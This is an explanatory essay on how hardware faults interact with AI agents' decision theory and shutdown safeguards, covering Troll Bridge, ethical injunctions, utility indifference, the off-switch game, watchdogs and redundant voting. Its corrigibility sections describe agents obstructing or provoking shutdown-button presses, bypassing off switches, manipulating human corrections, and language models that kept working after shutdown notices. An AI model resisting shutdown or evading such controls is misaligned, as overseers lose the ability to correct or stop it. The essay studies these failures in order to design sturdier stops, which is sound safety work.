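The defence also depends on the agent reading its own inclinations correctly. A fault could interfere with that, much as Lindsey's injected concepts led Claude models to claim out-of-place words as their own.

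EDT also fails in some other problems, even with better self-knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in a company and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher asks for \$100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

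Once the request arrives, there is a scandal if and only if the agent refuses to pay. Under EDT the agent pays, no matter how well it knows its own inclinations, because paying is evidence, under the terms of the request, that there is no scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses \$100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses \$0.6 million.

Another repair, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called ratification, is for agents to choose only an option they would still prefer after learning that they had decided on it. Both of Eve's options, \$1 and \$100, pass this test because she would prefer whichever one she had decided on. She could then pick the decision with the better average result, but the test doesn't include that step.

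### Trying the other option occasionally

An agent could also escape by exploring, which in machine learning means sometimes choosing at random to learn what happens when it does something it wouldn't normally do. If Eve explored by taking \$100 once in every ten million choices, a ray would be the cause only about 1% of the times she took it. The option would then be worth about \$90 to her, so she would start choosing it on purpose.

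The agent has to explore at least nine times as often as rays reverse its choices, which does little harm when rays are rare. On the defective chip that reversed one choice in a hundred, it would have to explore more than 8% of the time. In a vaccine store, that many random commands could do more damage than the faults.

Exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that knows when it is about to explore can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of its next action.

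An agent can learn the wrong lesson even when it explores unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But an applicant who concluded that stealing is worthwhile, and became the kind of person who steals, wouldn't get the job.

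### A proof that makes itself true

Eve falls into the trap only if she starts out nearly certain that she will take \$1. An agent that reasons by mathematical proof can fall into a similar trap without that starting belief. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that can take \$5 or \$10 and cares only about money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that \$5 pays more, it takes \$5. Otherwise, it takes \$10.

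The result relies on Löb's theorem, which is about what a system of mathematical axioms can prove about its own proofs. With $\Box P$ standing for "$P$ is provable", the theorem says

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P.$$

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would guarantee that $P$ is true, then it can prove $P$. This is surprising because one might expect a sensible system to be able to prove such a guarantee for every statement, not only for those it can already prove.

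Now let $P$ be the statement "if I take \$5, I get \$5, and if I take \$10, I get \$0".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes \$5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take \$10.
3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
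4. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes \$5.

The agent turns down \$10 because of a statement that is true only because it turns down \$10. Giving it more time to think doesn't help, because the extra time lets it find the proof.

One way to block such proofs is the chicken rule, which requires an agent to immediately take any action it proves it won't take. An agent with consistent axioms can then never prove in advance that it will reject a particular action.

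### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski's account of a result by Sam Eisenstat, uses a story to explain a problem with the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, getting blown up is worth −10, and going through the stream instead is worth 0.

In the first version, the agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and these axioms are inconsistent, meaning they prove a contradiction. The agent looks for proofs of what each action is worth and takes the action with the highest proven value. If it finds no proofs, it doesn't cross.

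Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also proved that crossing was worth 10 or 0. Its axioms would then give crossing two different values, which amounts to proving that it doesn't cross.
3. But the agent does cross, and its axioms can prove this as well by following its program step by step. So the axioms prove a contradiction.
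4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. This shows that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. The agent proves that crossing gets −10 and that not crossing gets 0, so it doesn't cross.

The post's own proof of this version supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem within that supposition. One commenter pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. The post's later versions avoid the problem by first supposing that $P$ is provable.

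Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded. The agent reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge. Consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proof can't establish that the bridge is safe.

An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. If it assigned a 1% chance to crossing for a bad reason, the expected value of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. In the second version, the agent uses probabilities and is certain of anything it can prove. It also follows a "chicken rule" that makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

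Suppose this agent could prove that crossing gets −10. It would then never cross for the expected value, so it could only cross because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would blow up. A proof that crossing gets −10 would therefore guarantee that crossing gets −10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent doesn't cross. It would do the same if the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion rather than weighing a risk of one.

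This is worse than Eve's situation. Eve would have taken the \$100 if she had doubted her own behaviour a little more, but the agent at the bridge ends up certain of the bad outcome no matter how confident it was in its own reasoning at the start.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts crossing at random as crossing for a bad reason. Demski reports, without giving details, that one type of learning agent could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 per crossing, until it found the proof and stopped. An ordinary learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

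### Reasonable and circular self-suspicion

Some people who replied to *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sensible. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore that its axioms are consistent. Only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski accepts that this may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof. He rejects it for the agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no earlier reason to think crossing is foolish.

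Another objection is that the result depends on how the programmer wrote the agent. If the first agent crossed by default when it had no useful proofs, the argument would fail. Demski replies that the troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent fell back on its default. He adds that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail.

The agent could perhaps stop thinking before it found the harmful proof, or go back to what it believed earlier, but it would need to know which thoughts to avoid. The proof is short, so the agent might find it early, and an agent that always stopped early wouldn't have thought long enough to form sensible expectations. If it wrongly decided that a useful line of thought was harmful, it couldn't discover the mistake.

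Demski would prefer agents to learn the consequences of their actions from experience, even when experience conflicts with what they could prove. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to cross the next one safely. One commenter worried about an agent that keeps an expectation its own logic contradicts. Demski accepts this contradiction because any agent whose expectations always agree with its proofs will refuse to cross. He also considers that the problem may be too hard, and he doesn't expect such situations to be common.

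The discussion also suggests how to tell reasonable self-suspicion from circular self-suspicion. Demski imagines a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players do this, that a poor player would play the following moves badly, and that she would therefore lose the queen for nothing, so she doesn't make the winning move.

A commenter replied that such caution can be wise, because a player whose skill varies from day to day and who has just made several bad moves should avoid plans that take skill to finish. Demski agreed, but still thought the reasoning was wrong if the move looked foolish only because she expected to play badly after it, and she expected to play badly only because she had made a foolish move. Vavova and Christensen similarly require that people have an independent reason to think they are mistaken.

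Freezing can ruin vaccines, so if the vaccine store's agent plans to cool a room to −5 °C, it can reasonably treat the plan as a sign of a fault and check its work, whether or not it has cooled a room that far before. But if the only argument against calling the night engineer is that the agent has never called her, it should decide based on what the call would achieve. The engineer can still wonder whether the agent is damaged, because her suspicion does not affect whether it calls.

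## Whether a rule to shut down survives the fault that triggers it

An intact agent can decide whether to keep running by comparing expected values, but a damaged agent has to make that comparison with whichever of its parts still work, and the damage itself may lead it to keep running.

### When an intact agent should stop

Suppose that running the vaccine store's agent is worth 100 if it is healthy and −1,000 if it is faulty, and that stopping is worth 0 either way. If the chance of a fault is $p$, running is worth

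$$100(1-p)-1000p=100-1100p.$$

This falls below 0 when $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so the agent should stop above that point. A larger loss from a faulty run lowers the threshold. If the loss were 10,000, the agent should stop at about 1%.

In the earlier data-centre example, this agent should carry on after one alarm, when the chance of a fault is 1%, and stop after two independent alarms, when the chance is 99%.

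Between those extremes, the agent may do better to pause and test itself again. Suppose a pause costs 5, and the test catches 90% of faults but also fails 5% of healthy agents. If the agent runs after passing and stops after failing, pausing is worth

$$-5+0.95\times100(1-p)-0.1\times1000p=90-195p.$$

| Chance of a fault | Run | Pause and retest | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 89.8 | 0 |
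| 5% | 45 | 80 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | 51 | 0 |
| 40% | −340 | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | −560 | −27 | 0 |

Pausing is the best option when the chance of a fault is between about 1.1% and 46%. This assumes that nothing goes wrong during the pause, which is reasonable for a cold room that stays cold for several minutes. It also assumes that the fault doesn't spoil the test. If the test caught only 10% of faults, pausing would be worth $90-995p$ and would never be the best option.

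This arithmetic depends on numbers that a fault can change. If a flipped sign bit turns the −1,000 into 1,000, running is worth $100+900p$. The agent then never stops, and the more certain it is that it has a fault, the more it prefers to keep running. A flipped bit in the error count could also hide the evidence of a fault, and a faulty comparison could make the agent choose wrongly even when its calculation is correct.

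### Deciding before the fault happens

One way around this is to settle the matter while the agent is still sound, as the pilot can by choosing a policy before take-off. Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) applies this idea to an AI that can rewrite its own code and whose goals are still unfinished. The AI has a rule that if it ever decides that it should deceive its programmers, it carries out a controlled shutdown instead, meaning an orderly stop by its own software. The argument for the rule goes like this:

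1. The agent knows that its goals are incomplete and may go wrong.
2. If a later version of the agent decides to deceive the programmers, a malfunction is a much likelier explanation than a good reason.
3. The present agent cares about what the programmers are trying to achieve, so it wants a malfunctioning successor to stop.
4. A malfunctioning successor that worked out whether to stop would use its damaged goals, and would probably decline.
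5. The stop must therefore happen automatically, without the successor recalculating what is best.

The second premise is about probabilities. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is damaged, a damaged agent has a 10% chance of planning a deception, and a healthy one has a one-in-a-million chance. Then ten in eleven of the agents that plan a deception are damaged, which is far above the stopping threshold of one in eleven.

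The programmers would have reason to distrust a plan to deceive them no matter how often the agent had made such plans before, so this isn't the circular self-suspicion that trapped Eve.

The fourth premise is less likely to hold for hardware faults than for the badly designed goals Yudkowsky had in mind. (His phrase "corrupted hardware" refers to human brains, which tend to find self-serving conclusions convincing.) If a bit flip has changed the target temperature to −5 °C, the agent will expect to do well by continuing, and the premise holds. If the flip changed only a stored temperature reading, the agent's goal is intact, and it would probably agree to stop once it saw good evidence of a fault. Errors scattered through its arithmetic could lead it either to continue or to stop.

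An automatic rule still helps in those cases, because it needs much less working hardware than a fresh decision does. A stopping routine might take up a kilobyte, while the weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up 14 gigabytes. If the same memory holds both, a random bit flip is 14 million times as likely to hit the weights. This comparison doesn't apply to a defective processor that runs both.

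Alternatively, the agent could redo the calculation and allow for its own possible corruption, but Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning could be corrupted too. He didn't claim to know how to build an agent that keeps its shutdown rule. He hadn't worked out the mathematics of a rule that survives while the agent rewrites itself, and he was unsure whether any rule should hold in every possible situation.

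### Objections to an automatic stop

Readers of Yudkowsky's posts raised several problems, and he answered some of them. One reader pointed out that a controlled shutdown relies on software, which one should presume is corrupt by then, and preferred to pull the plug or take an axe to the processor. Yudkowsky thought very simple processes could carry out a stop such as saving the agent to disk. He also expected a well-designed agent to check its code in advance to make sure that no possibly faulty part could act before the stop did.

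A simple shutdown routine is less likely to fail, but even a short one can fail if it runs on a faulty core. Saving the agent to disk also saves the damage, so engineers should restart from an older copy and keep the saved one for diagnosis.

Another reader argued that a capable agent would plan around the trigger. If it foresaw that a plan would lead it to a forbidden thought and a shutdown, it would look for another route to the same goal, so the programmers would have to anticipate every such route. Yudkowsky replied that they need to describe only the error, which should be simpler than the whole system that produces it. He added that reasoning about how to avoid the trigger should itself be visible inside the system and cause a shutdown. The reader doubted that programmers could write even that simpler description correctly.

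For current language models, the doubt seems justified. Yudkowsky assumed that the stopping routine could read the agent's intentions directly, and nobody can yet read a neural network's intentions reliably. But memory faults happen without any plan to avoid shutdown, so the objection applies only if the damage leaves the agent both competent and committed to the wrong goal. Even then, the agent in the vaccine store has no reason to evade a trigger unless it can tell that the trigger would keep it from reaching that goal.

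An automatic rule will also stop some healthy agents. If a detector gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, an operator with 10,000 agents would see about one needless stop an hour, but a real fault only about once every 100 hours. Each needless stop loses 100. Since the agent doesn't weigh the alarm again when it sounds, the designers have to weigh it in advance, separately for each kind of device. A single alarm that should be ignored in a data centre could justify stopping a chip in orbit, where it would mean a 91% chance of an error.

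The trigger needs careful wording. One reader asked whether a system that shuts down when it deceives itself should also shut down when it forgets or rounds something. Yudkowsky distinguished between vague memories and false ones. Someone who eats salad half the time and chicken half the time can forget yesterday's lunch and still accurately believe that each is equally likely. Someone who falsely remembers eating cyanide will call the poison centre. An agent that rounds 5.02 °C to 5 °C likewise doesn't need to stop, but one that finds a reading of 500 °C in its log should at least check it.

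The hardest objection is that people may depend on the system. A reader asked what could guarantee a safe shutdown if an AI detected its own malfunction while running critical infrastructure. Yudkowsky accepted that inaction isn't safe, but thought it safer than running an AI whose values have gone wrong.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, show how hard it can be to define a safe shutdown. They consider an agent that receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it first dismantles what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. If a hardware fault triggered the shutdown, a damaged agent would be operating heavy machinery during that time, and a more orderly shutdown would require it to do more things correctly.

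Finally, nothing in the rule stops the agent from removing it. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to keep the rule only because its ordinary reasoning supported doing so, and thought a rule that forced the agent to keep it would be dangerous. A fault in the agent's reasoning could therefore lead it to drop the rule the next time it rewrote its code. He suggested that a decision to drop the rule might also trigger a shutdown, but didn't know how to make this work consistently. Engineers can avoid the problem by putting the rule in software that the agent can't edit.

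### When stopping looks like bad news

An agent with sound reasoning may also refuse to stop if it follows EDT. In an invented example, half of all agents of a certain type have a fault, which has already ruined stock worth 200 that cannot be recovered. Future outcomes have the same values as before: 100 for a healthy run, −1,000 for a faulty one and 0 for stopping. In records from an earlier version of the software, 99% of the agents that stopped were faulty, compared with 1% of those that kept running.

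An agent that follows EDT uses those conditional probabilities:

$$\text{run: } 0.99\times100+0.01\times(-1200)=87$$

$$\text{stop: } 0.99\times(-200)+0.01\times0=-198$$

Under CDT, the agent uses a 50% chance of a fault for both options, because its choice can't affect whether it already has one:

$$\text{run: } 0.5\times100+0.5\times(-1200)=-550$$

$$\text{stop: } 0.5\times(-200)+0.5\times0=-100$$

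The EDT agent keeps running because stopping would be a sign that it was faulty and had lost the stock. The ruined stock makes stopping look worse, but EDT would make the same mistake without it, scoring running at 89 and stopping at 0. FDT favors stopping, as CDT does, as long as the healthy and faulty agents all still run the same decision procedure, since a procedure that always stops averages −100, compared with −550 for one that always runs.

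Unlike Eve's mistake, this one doesn't confirm itself. If every new agent keeps running, half of the running agents will be faulty, and the records will eventually show it. EDT will then score running at −550. Stopping can't score below −200, so the agents will switch to stopping. But they learn this only after suffering the losses, which is too late if a single faulty run could be a disaster.

According to the tickle defence, EDT and CDT agree if the agent can observe whatever made the earlier agents stop. Suppose they stopped because they failed a self-test. An agent that has failed the test has a 99% chance of a fault whatever it does next, so running is worth −1,187 and stopping −198. An agent that has passed has a 1% chance, so running is worth 87 and stopping −2. Both theories therefore recommend stopping after a failed test and running after a pass. The defence doesn't help if the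 fault influences the choice in a way the agent can't observe, or if it changes the test result before the agent reads it.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

AI safety researchers have studied the related problem of how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Soares and colleagues want an agent that shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and passes the same behaviour on to any agents it builds. They also want it to repair a broken button, or at least report it. They worry that programmers may give an agent the wrong goal. A hardware fault can also produce a wrong goal, but it can damage whatever was supposed to keep the agent obedient as well.

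In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In the simplest version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the designers set the value of shutting down after a press equal to the most the agent could achieve by working. The agent will give up some value to prevent a press if they set this too low, or to cause one if they set it too high, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm the programmers.

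A bit flip can do the same thing to a value that the designers set correctly. Suppose the agent's work is worth 100, the correct value of shutting down after a button press is also 100, and refusing to shut down after a press is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can give up 10 units of value to either obstruct the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke a press, which raises it to 90%. The table shows what happens when a bit flips in the value of shutting down, which is stored in the 32-bit format described earlier.

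| Bit that flips | Value of shutting down | Before a press, the agent | After a press, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | leaves the button alone | shuts down |
| Lowest exponent bit | 50 | obstructs the button | shuts down |
| Next exponent bit | 400 | provokes a press | shuts down |
| Sign bit | −100 | obstructs the button | keeps working |

In the full version, the agent doesn't rely on one stored number. It calculates the compensation for each action it considers:

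$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

$U_N$ is the value the agent places on its normal work, and $U_S$ is a separate scale that rewards shutting down. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives $U_S+f(a)$, which on average equals what it would have received without the press. Recalculating would correct a single flipped number, but wouldn't help if the circuit doing the calculation was defective.

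One strength of this design is that its guarantee can survive damage to the agent's preferences, because it doesn't depend on the contents of $U_N$, which Soares and colleagues treat as untrustworthy from the start. If a fault changes the target temperature to −5 °C and the compensation is calculated from the same damaged goal, the agent still has no reason to resist the button being pressed. Since $f(a)$ is fixed before the press, an error in it can't affect what the agent does afterwards. However, $U_S$, the calculation of $f$, and the agent's ability to recognise a press must all survive the fault.

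The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues prove that it would give up any amount of its ability to shut down for even the smallest gain in its normal work. This is a serious weakness on hardware that wears out, because if a stuck circuit disconnected the button, the agent wouldn't spend even a second repairing the connection.

A further problem is that the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it benefits from arranging a press whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because heads is then the only outcome without a press. They compare this to evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy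 of managing the news", and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

The same flaw would make the agent careless about faults. Suppose engineers connect the button to a fault detector, so that an alarm triggers it. The agent then plans as if no alarm will ever sound. It would choose an overheated chip over a slightly slower cool one, even if that choice made a fault almost certain.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) describes an agent that would prefer that nobody pressed the shutdown button, but has an absolute duty not to interfere and another to comply. This design doesn't use compensation to balance the agent's incentives, so there is no such balance for a bit flip to upset. The agent still has to store the duties and recognise what counts as interference, and a fault could damage either.

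### Deferring to someone who may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what a person wants, though it is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to the person, who can then switch it off. The robot allows the shutdown because the person's pressing the switch is evidence of what the person wants.

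Suppose the plan has a 95% chance of being worth 100 to the person and a 5% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth 45 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case it is and stops the plan exactly when it is harmful, waiting for their decision is worth 95. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this incentive disappears as the robot becomes certain. If a flipped bit changes the 5% to 0%, the robot expects 100 from acting at once. If it also thinks the person would wrongly stop a good plan 1% of the time, it expects only 99 from waiting, so it bypasses the switch. As an example of justified disobedience, they describe a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. A robot with a corrupted belief could wrongly disobey a competent engineer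 for the same reason.

The approach can also fail in an undamaged agent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that an agent that learns from corrections has an incentive to manipulate people into giving ones that remove obstacles to a higher score.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests this kind of agent with an error in its preferences. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error that makes it value the two risky outcomes at 2 and 54, so it takes the risky option whatever anyone tells it. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50. This takes 2.5 off the average, so no instructions from the human can make the average positive.

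Adding a shutdown option halfway along the risky path doesn't help. The agent with the sign error values continuing at either 2 or 54 and shutting down at 0, so it ignores the shutdown instruction in both cases. In Carey's example, a programmer introduces the error, but a single flipped sign bit could also turn −52 into 52 in the same formula and give the agent the same incentives.

The result changes when the designers hard-code the shutdown, so that the instruction overrides the agent's calculations. The human can then order the safe option, and a shutdown if the agent disobeys. The human gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the agent can reach the same outcome by a path that avoids the override, the faulty agent takes it, and the average is negative again. A naive version of utility indifference works if this detour is slightly worse for the agent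 than the ordinary path and fails if it is slightly better.

Carey concludes that a shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole agent being free of errors. The agent should have no incentive to remove this module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the rest of its design is wrong. This is good advice for hardware faults too, but a proof that the module's code is correct does not guarantee that a particular chip will execute it correctly.

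### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has made a more recent proposal. It starts from a theorem about agents that can influence their shutdown button, which Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Given six assumptions about its preferences, such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

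Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It might prefer making ten deliveries in a day to making nine, but it has no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life. When it has to choose between lives of different lengths, it chooses at random. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in grid worlds to behave nearly this way while collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had.

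The guarantee should survive many faults, because it doesn't depend on what the agent prefers among lives of the same length. If a fault flips the agent's target temperature to −5 °C, the agent will freeze the vaccines for as long as it runs, but the new target gives it no reason to run longer. A fault that made the agent prefer longer lives would remove the protection. In a neural network, one fault could damage both the target and the agent's indifference to how long it runs.

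Thorstad objects that an agent should sometimes extend its run because the extra time would let it do more good. If a short run collects one coin and a long run collects 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, and the loss grows with the value of the longer run.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. A shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply, much as a dog may drop something it would rather eat because its owner asks. Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires an agent that is badly confused about people's preferences or largely indifferent to them. That may be a strong assumption about a well-trained agent, but a fault in the agent's goals or reasoning could make it true.

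Thorstad's version of the problem suits faulty agents better than Thornley's in one respect. Thornley requires that the agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent whose actions would lead to disaster may do well to encourage people to shut it down. An agent that suspects a memory fault should be free to report it and ask to be shut down. Under most of the other proposals, the agent waits for a person to notice the fault.

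In experiments that Thorstad reviews, some leading language models kept working after a notice that the next step would shut them down, although clearer instructions greatly reduced this. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to run such tests on a wider range of tasks by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. A model that obeys explicit requests might still keep working when its memory-error count rises, because it would have to infer for itself that someone wants it to stop.

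### Stops that work without the agent

Unlike every design so far, an external stop doesn't depend on any part of the agent's own computation. The most common kind is a watchdog timer, a countdown that runs on a separate circuit. The agent's software has to restart the countdown at regular intervals, perhaps every second. If it doesn't, the circuit resets the machine or cuts its power. A frozen program can't restart the countdown, so a fault that freezes the software also triggers the stop.

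An ordinary watchdog doesn't catch an agent that runs smoothly towards the wrong goal. The agent that is freezing vaccines restarts the countdown every second, as a healthy one would. Some stricter watchdogs also reset the machine if the signal comes too early, which can catch a program stuck in a short loop. Others send a changing question and accept only the correct answer. The vaccine store could use a known-answer test, which would require the agent to choose the right command for an invented set of temperatures before the circuit lets it continue, though passing would show only that the agent handled the test correctly.

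Another kind of external stop monitors the result rather than the agent. A mechanical thermostat in each cold room could cut off the cooling at 2 °C, whatever command arrives. It would work equally well against a flipped target, a wrong calculation and a corrupted message, because each makes the room too cold. But the engineers have to know in advance which results are dangerous, which is easy for vaccines and much harder for an agent that writes software or answers email.

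Engineers also try to design stop mechanisms so that a fault in the mechanism causes a stop. In a train's air brakes, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. Similarly, an agent's power could run through a relay that stays closed only while a monitor keeps sending a signal. This design causes more needless stops, because the agent also stops when only the monitor has failed.

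An external stop must be separate from the agent. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous fault each hour, and the stop fails one time in a thousand when needed. If the two failures are independent, they happen together about once in a billion hours. If 1% of the agent's faults also disable the stop, for instance through a shared power supply, the combined failure is about eleven times as common.

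### Safe mode

When a spacecraft's software detects a serious problem, the spacecraft usually enters safe mode rather than shutting down, because without power, heat and a radio link it could be lost for good. It turns off its instruments, keeps its batteries charged and its radio on, and waits for instructions from Earth. People whose reasoning the fault can't have affected then decide what to do next.

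NASA's Curiosity rover had a memory fault on Mars in February 2013. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the rover stayed in contact but sent only its current status, not its recorded data. The status showed that its computer hadn't gone into its daily sleep mode as planned. Tests on Earth pointed to corrupted memory in a location the computer used to find its files. Engineers switched the rover to its second computer, which put it into safe mode as expected, then restored it to operation over several days.

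The rover's first computer failed to carry out a routine controlled stop because of a fault in its own memory. Recovery relied on a decision made on Earth and a second computer that didn't share the damaged memory. This is only one case, and the rover wasn't an agent whose goals could make it resist a stop, but it shows that even a simple, well-tested stopping routine can fail along with the memory it depends on.

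### Systems that can't safely stop

Stopping is dangerous for some systems. An aircraft can't shut down its flight controls in mid-air, and a self-driving car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. A nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps producing heat.

In the example at the start, stopping was worth 0. If it is worth $s$ instead, the agent should stop when

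$$p>\frac{100-s}{1100}.$$

If stopping causes a loss of 600, the threshold rises from 9% to 64%, so the agent should sometimes keep running even when it is more likely than not to be faulty. If the loss is 1,000 or more, the agent should never stop, and a rule that forces it to stop will do harm.

Engineers can lower the threshold by giving the system a simpler fallback. After some memory errors, a pacemaker switches to a basic backup rhythm instead of stopping. A self-driving car can pull over to the hard shoulder if the part that steers it there still works.

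In the vaccine store, cutting all power would let the stock warm up. But if stopping the agent leaves each room under a simple thermostat set to 5 °C, the store loses only the agent's planning and stock control. If that arrangement is worth 80, compared with 100 for a healthy agent, the threshold falls to under 2%, and the engineers can stop the agent on much weaker evidence.

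## Redundant copies and voting

Many jobs have no fallback as simple as a thermostat that can take over control of a cold room. Another way to keep working through a fault is to run several copies of the agent and follow the majority. The damaged copy doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong, because the others can outvote it.

### Voting with three copies

Suppose three copies of the vaccine store's agent run on separate machines and send their commands to a voter, a device that passes on any command that at least two of them agree on. Each copy is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The vote can go wrong only if two or three copies are wrong, and the chance of that is

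$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

If $p$ is 1%, this comes to 0.0298%, about 34 times lower than for a single copy. The formula slightly overstates the risk of failure, because it counts two wrong copies as a failure even if their commands differ. Two random bit flips will rarely produce the same wrong command. When all three commands differ, the voter can detect that there is no majority and switch the rooms to their thermostats.

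Voting helps only while most copies work, so permanent faults are a problem if nobody replaces the broken machines. If machines fail at a constant rate and last a year on average, a group of three loses its working majority after ten months on average, sooner than a single machine fails. The group is far more reliable than a single machine in the first weeks, but less reliable after about eight months.

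Two healthy copies of a language model may word the same plan differently, so the voter has to compare their commands rather than their text. For numbers, it can take the middle value. If the copies output 5.0, 5.1 and −5.0 °C, the middle value is 5.0 °C, while the average is 1.7 °C.

### Faults that strike every copy

A common-cause fault is one fault that affects several supposedly independent copies at once, such as a power surge or a wrong reading from a thermometer that they all use. If a tenth of each copy's failures are of this kind, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, and each fails separately 0.9% of the time. The chance of a wrong vote is then

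$$0.001+0.999\,(3\times0.009^2-2\times0.009^3)\approx0.00124,$$

or 0.124%, about four times as high as before. Adding copies hardly helps:

| Copies | All failures independent | One tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Halving the proportion of failures that the copies share, from a tenth to a twentieth, lowers the chance of a wrong vote more than increasing the number of copies from three to seven. With three copies and a twentieth of failures shared, the chance is 0.077%. A second power supply may therefore be a better purchase than four more copies.

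### Who checks the voter

The voter is also hardware, and if it fails, it can pass on the wrong command even when all three copies are correct. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1956) asked how a machine could work reliably if every part, including the voters, sometimes failed. He proposed copying the voters as well and voting again at each stage of the computation, so that later voters correct earlier mistakes. By his calculation, the three-way version can work only if each voter is wrong less than one time in six, and it needs a great many parts.

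The copies' outputs must still be combined into a single action, and the part that combines them can also fail. Engineers therefore make this final voter as simple as they can. In the vaccine store, three copies could each control a relay, wired so that the cooling runs only when at least two relays are closed. Relays can stick, but a few relays have far fewer ways to fail than a language model on a GPU.

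### A copy that tells different parties different things

Some systems have no central voter that sees every copy's answer, so their computers have to agree by exchanging messages. A faulty computer can then do more damage by sending different messages to different recipients. A worn circuit can cause this by putting out a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1.

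Imagine three controllers, A, B and C, that must agree on the temperature of a room. A is faulty and sends 2 °C to B and 8 °C to C. B and C compare notes, and B reports that A sent 2 °C. C can't tell whether A sent two different values or B is misreporting what it received. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved that no further exchange of messages can solve this for three participants. To tolerate $f$ faulty participants, a system needs at least

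$$3f+1$$

of them, which means four for one fault and seven for two. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after the paper's story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

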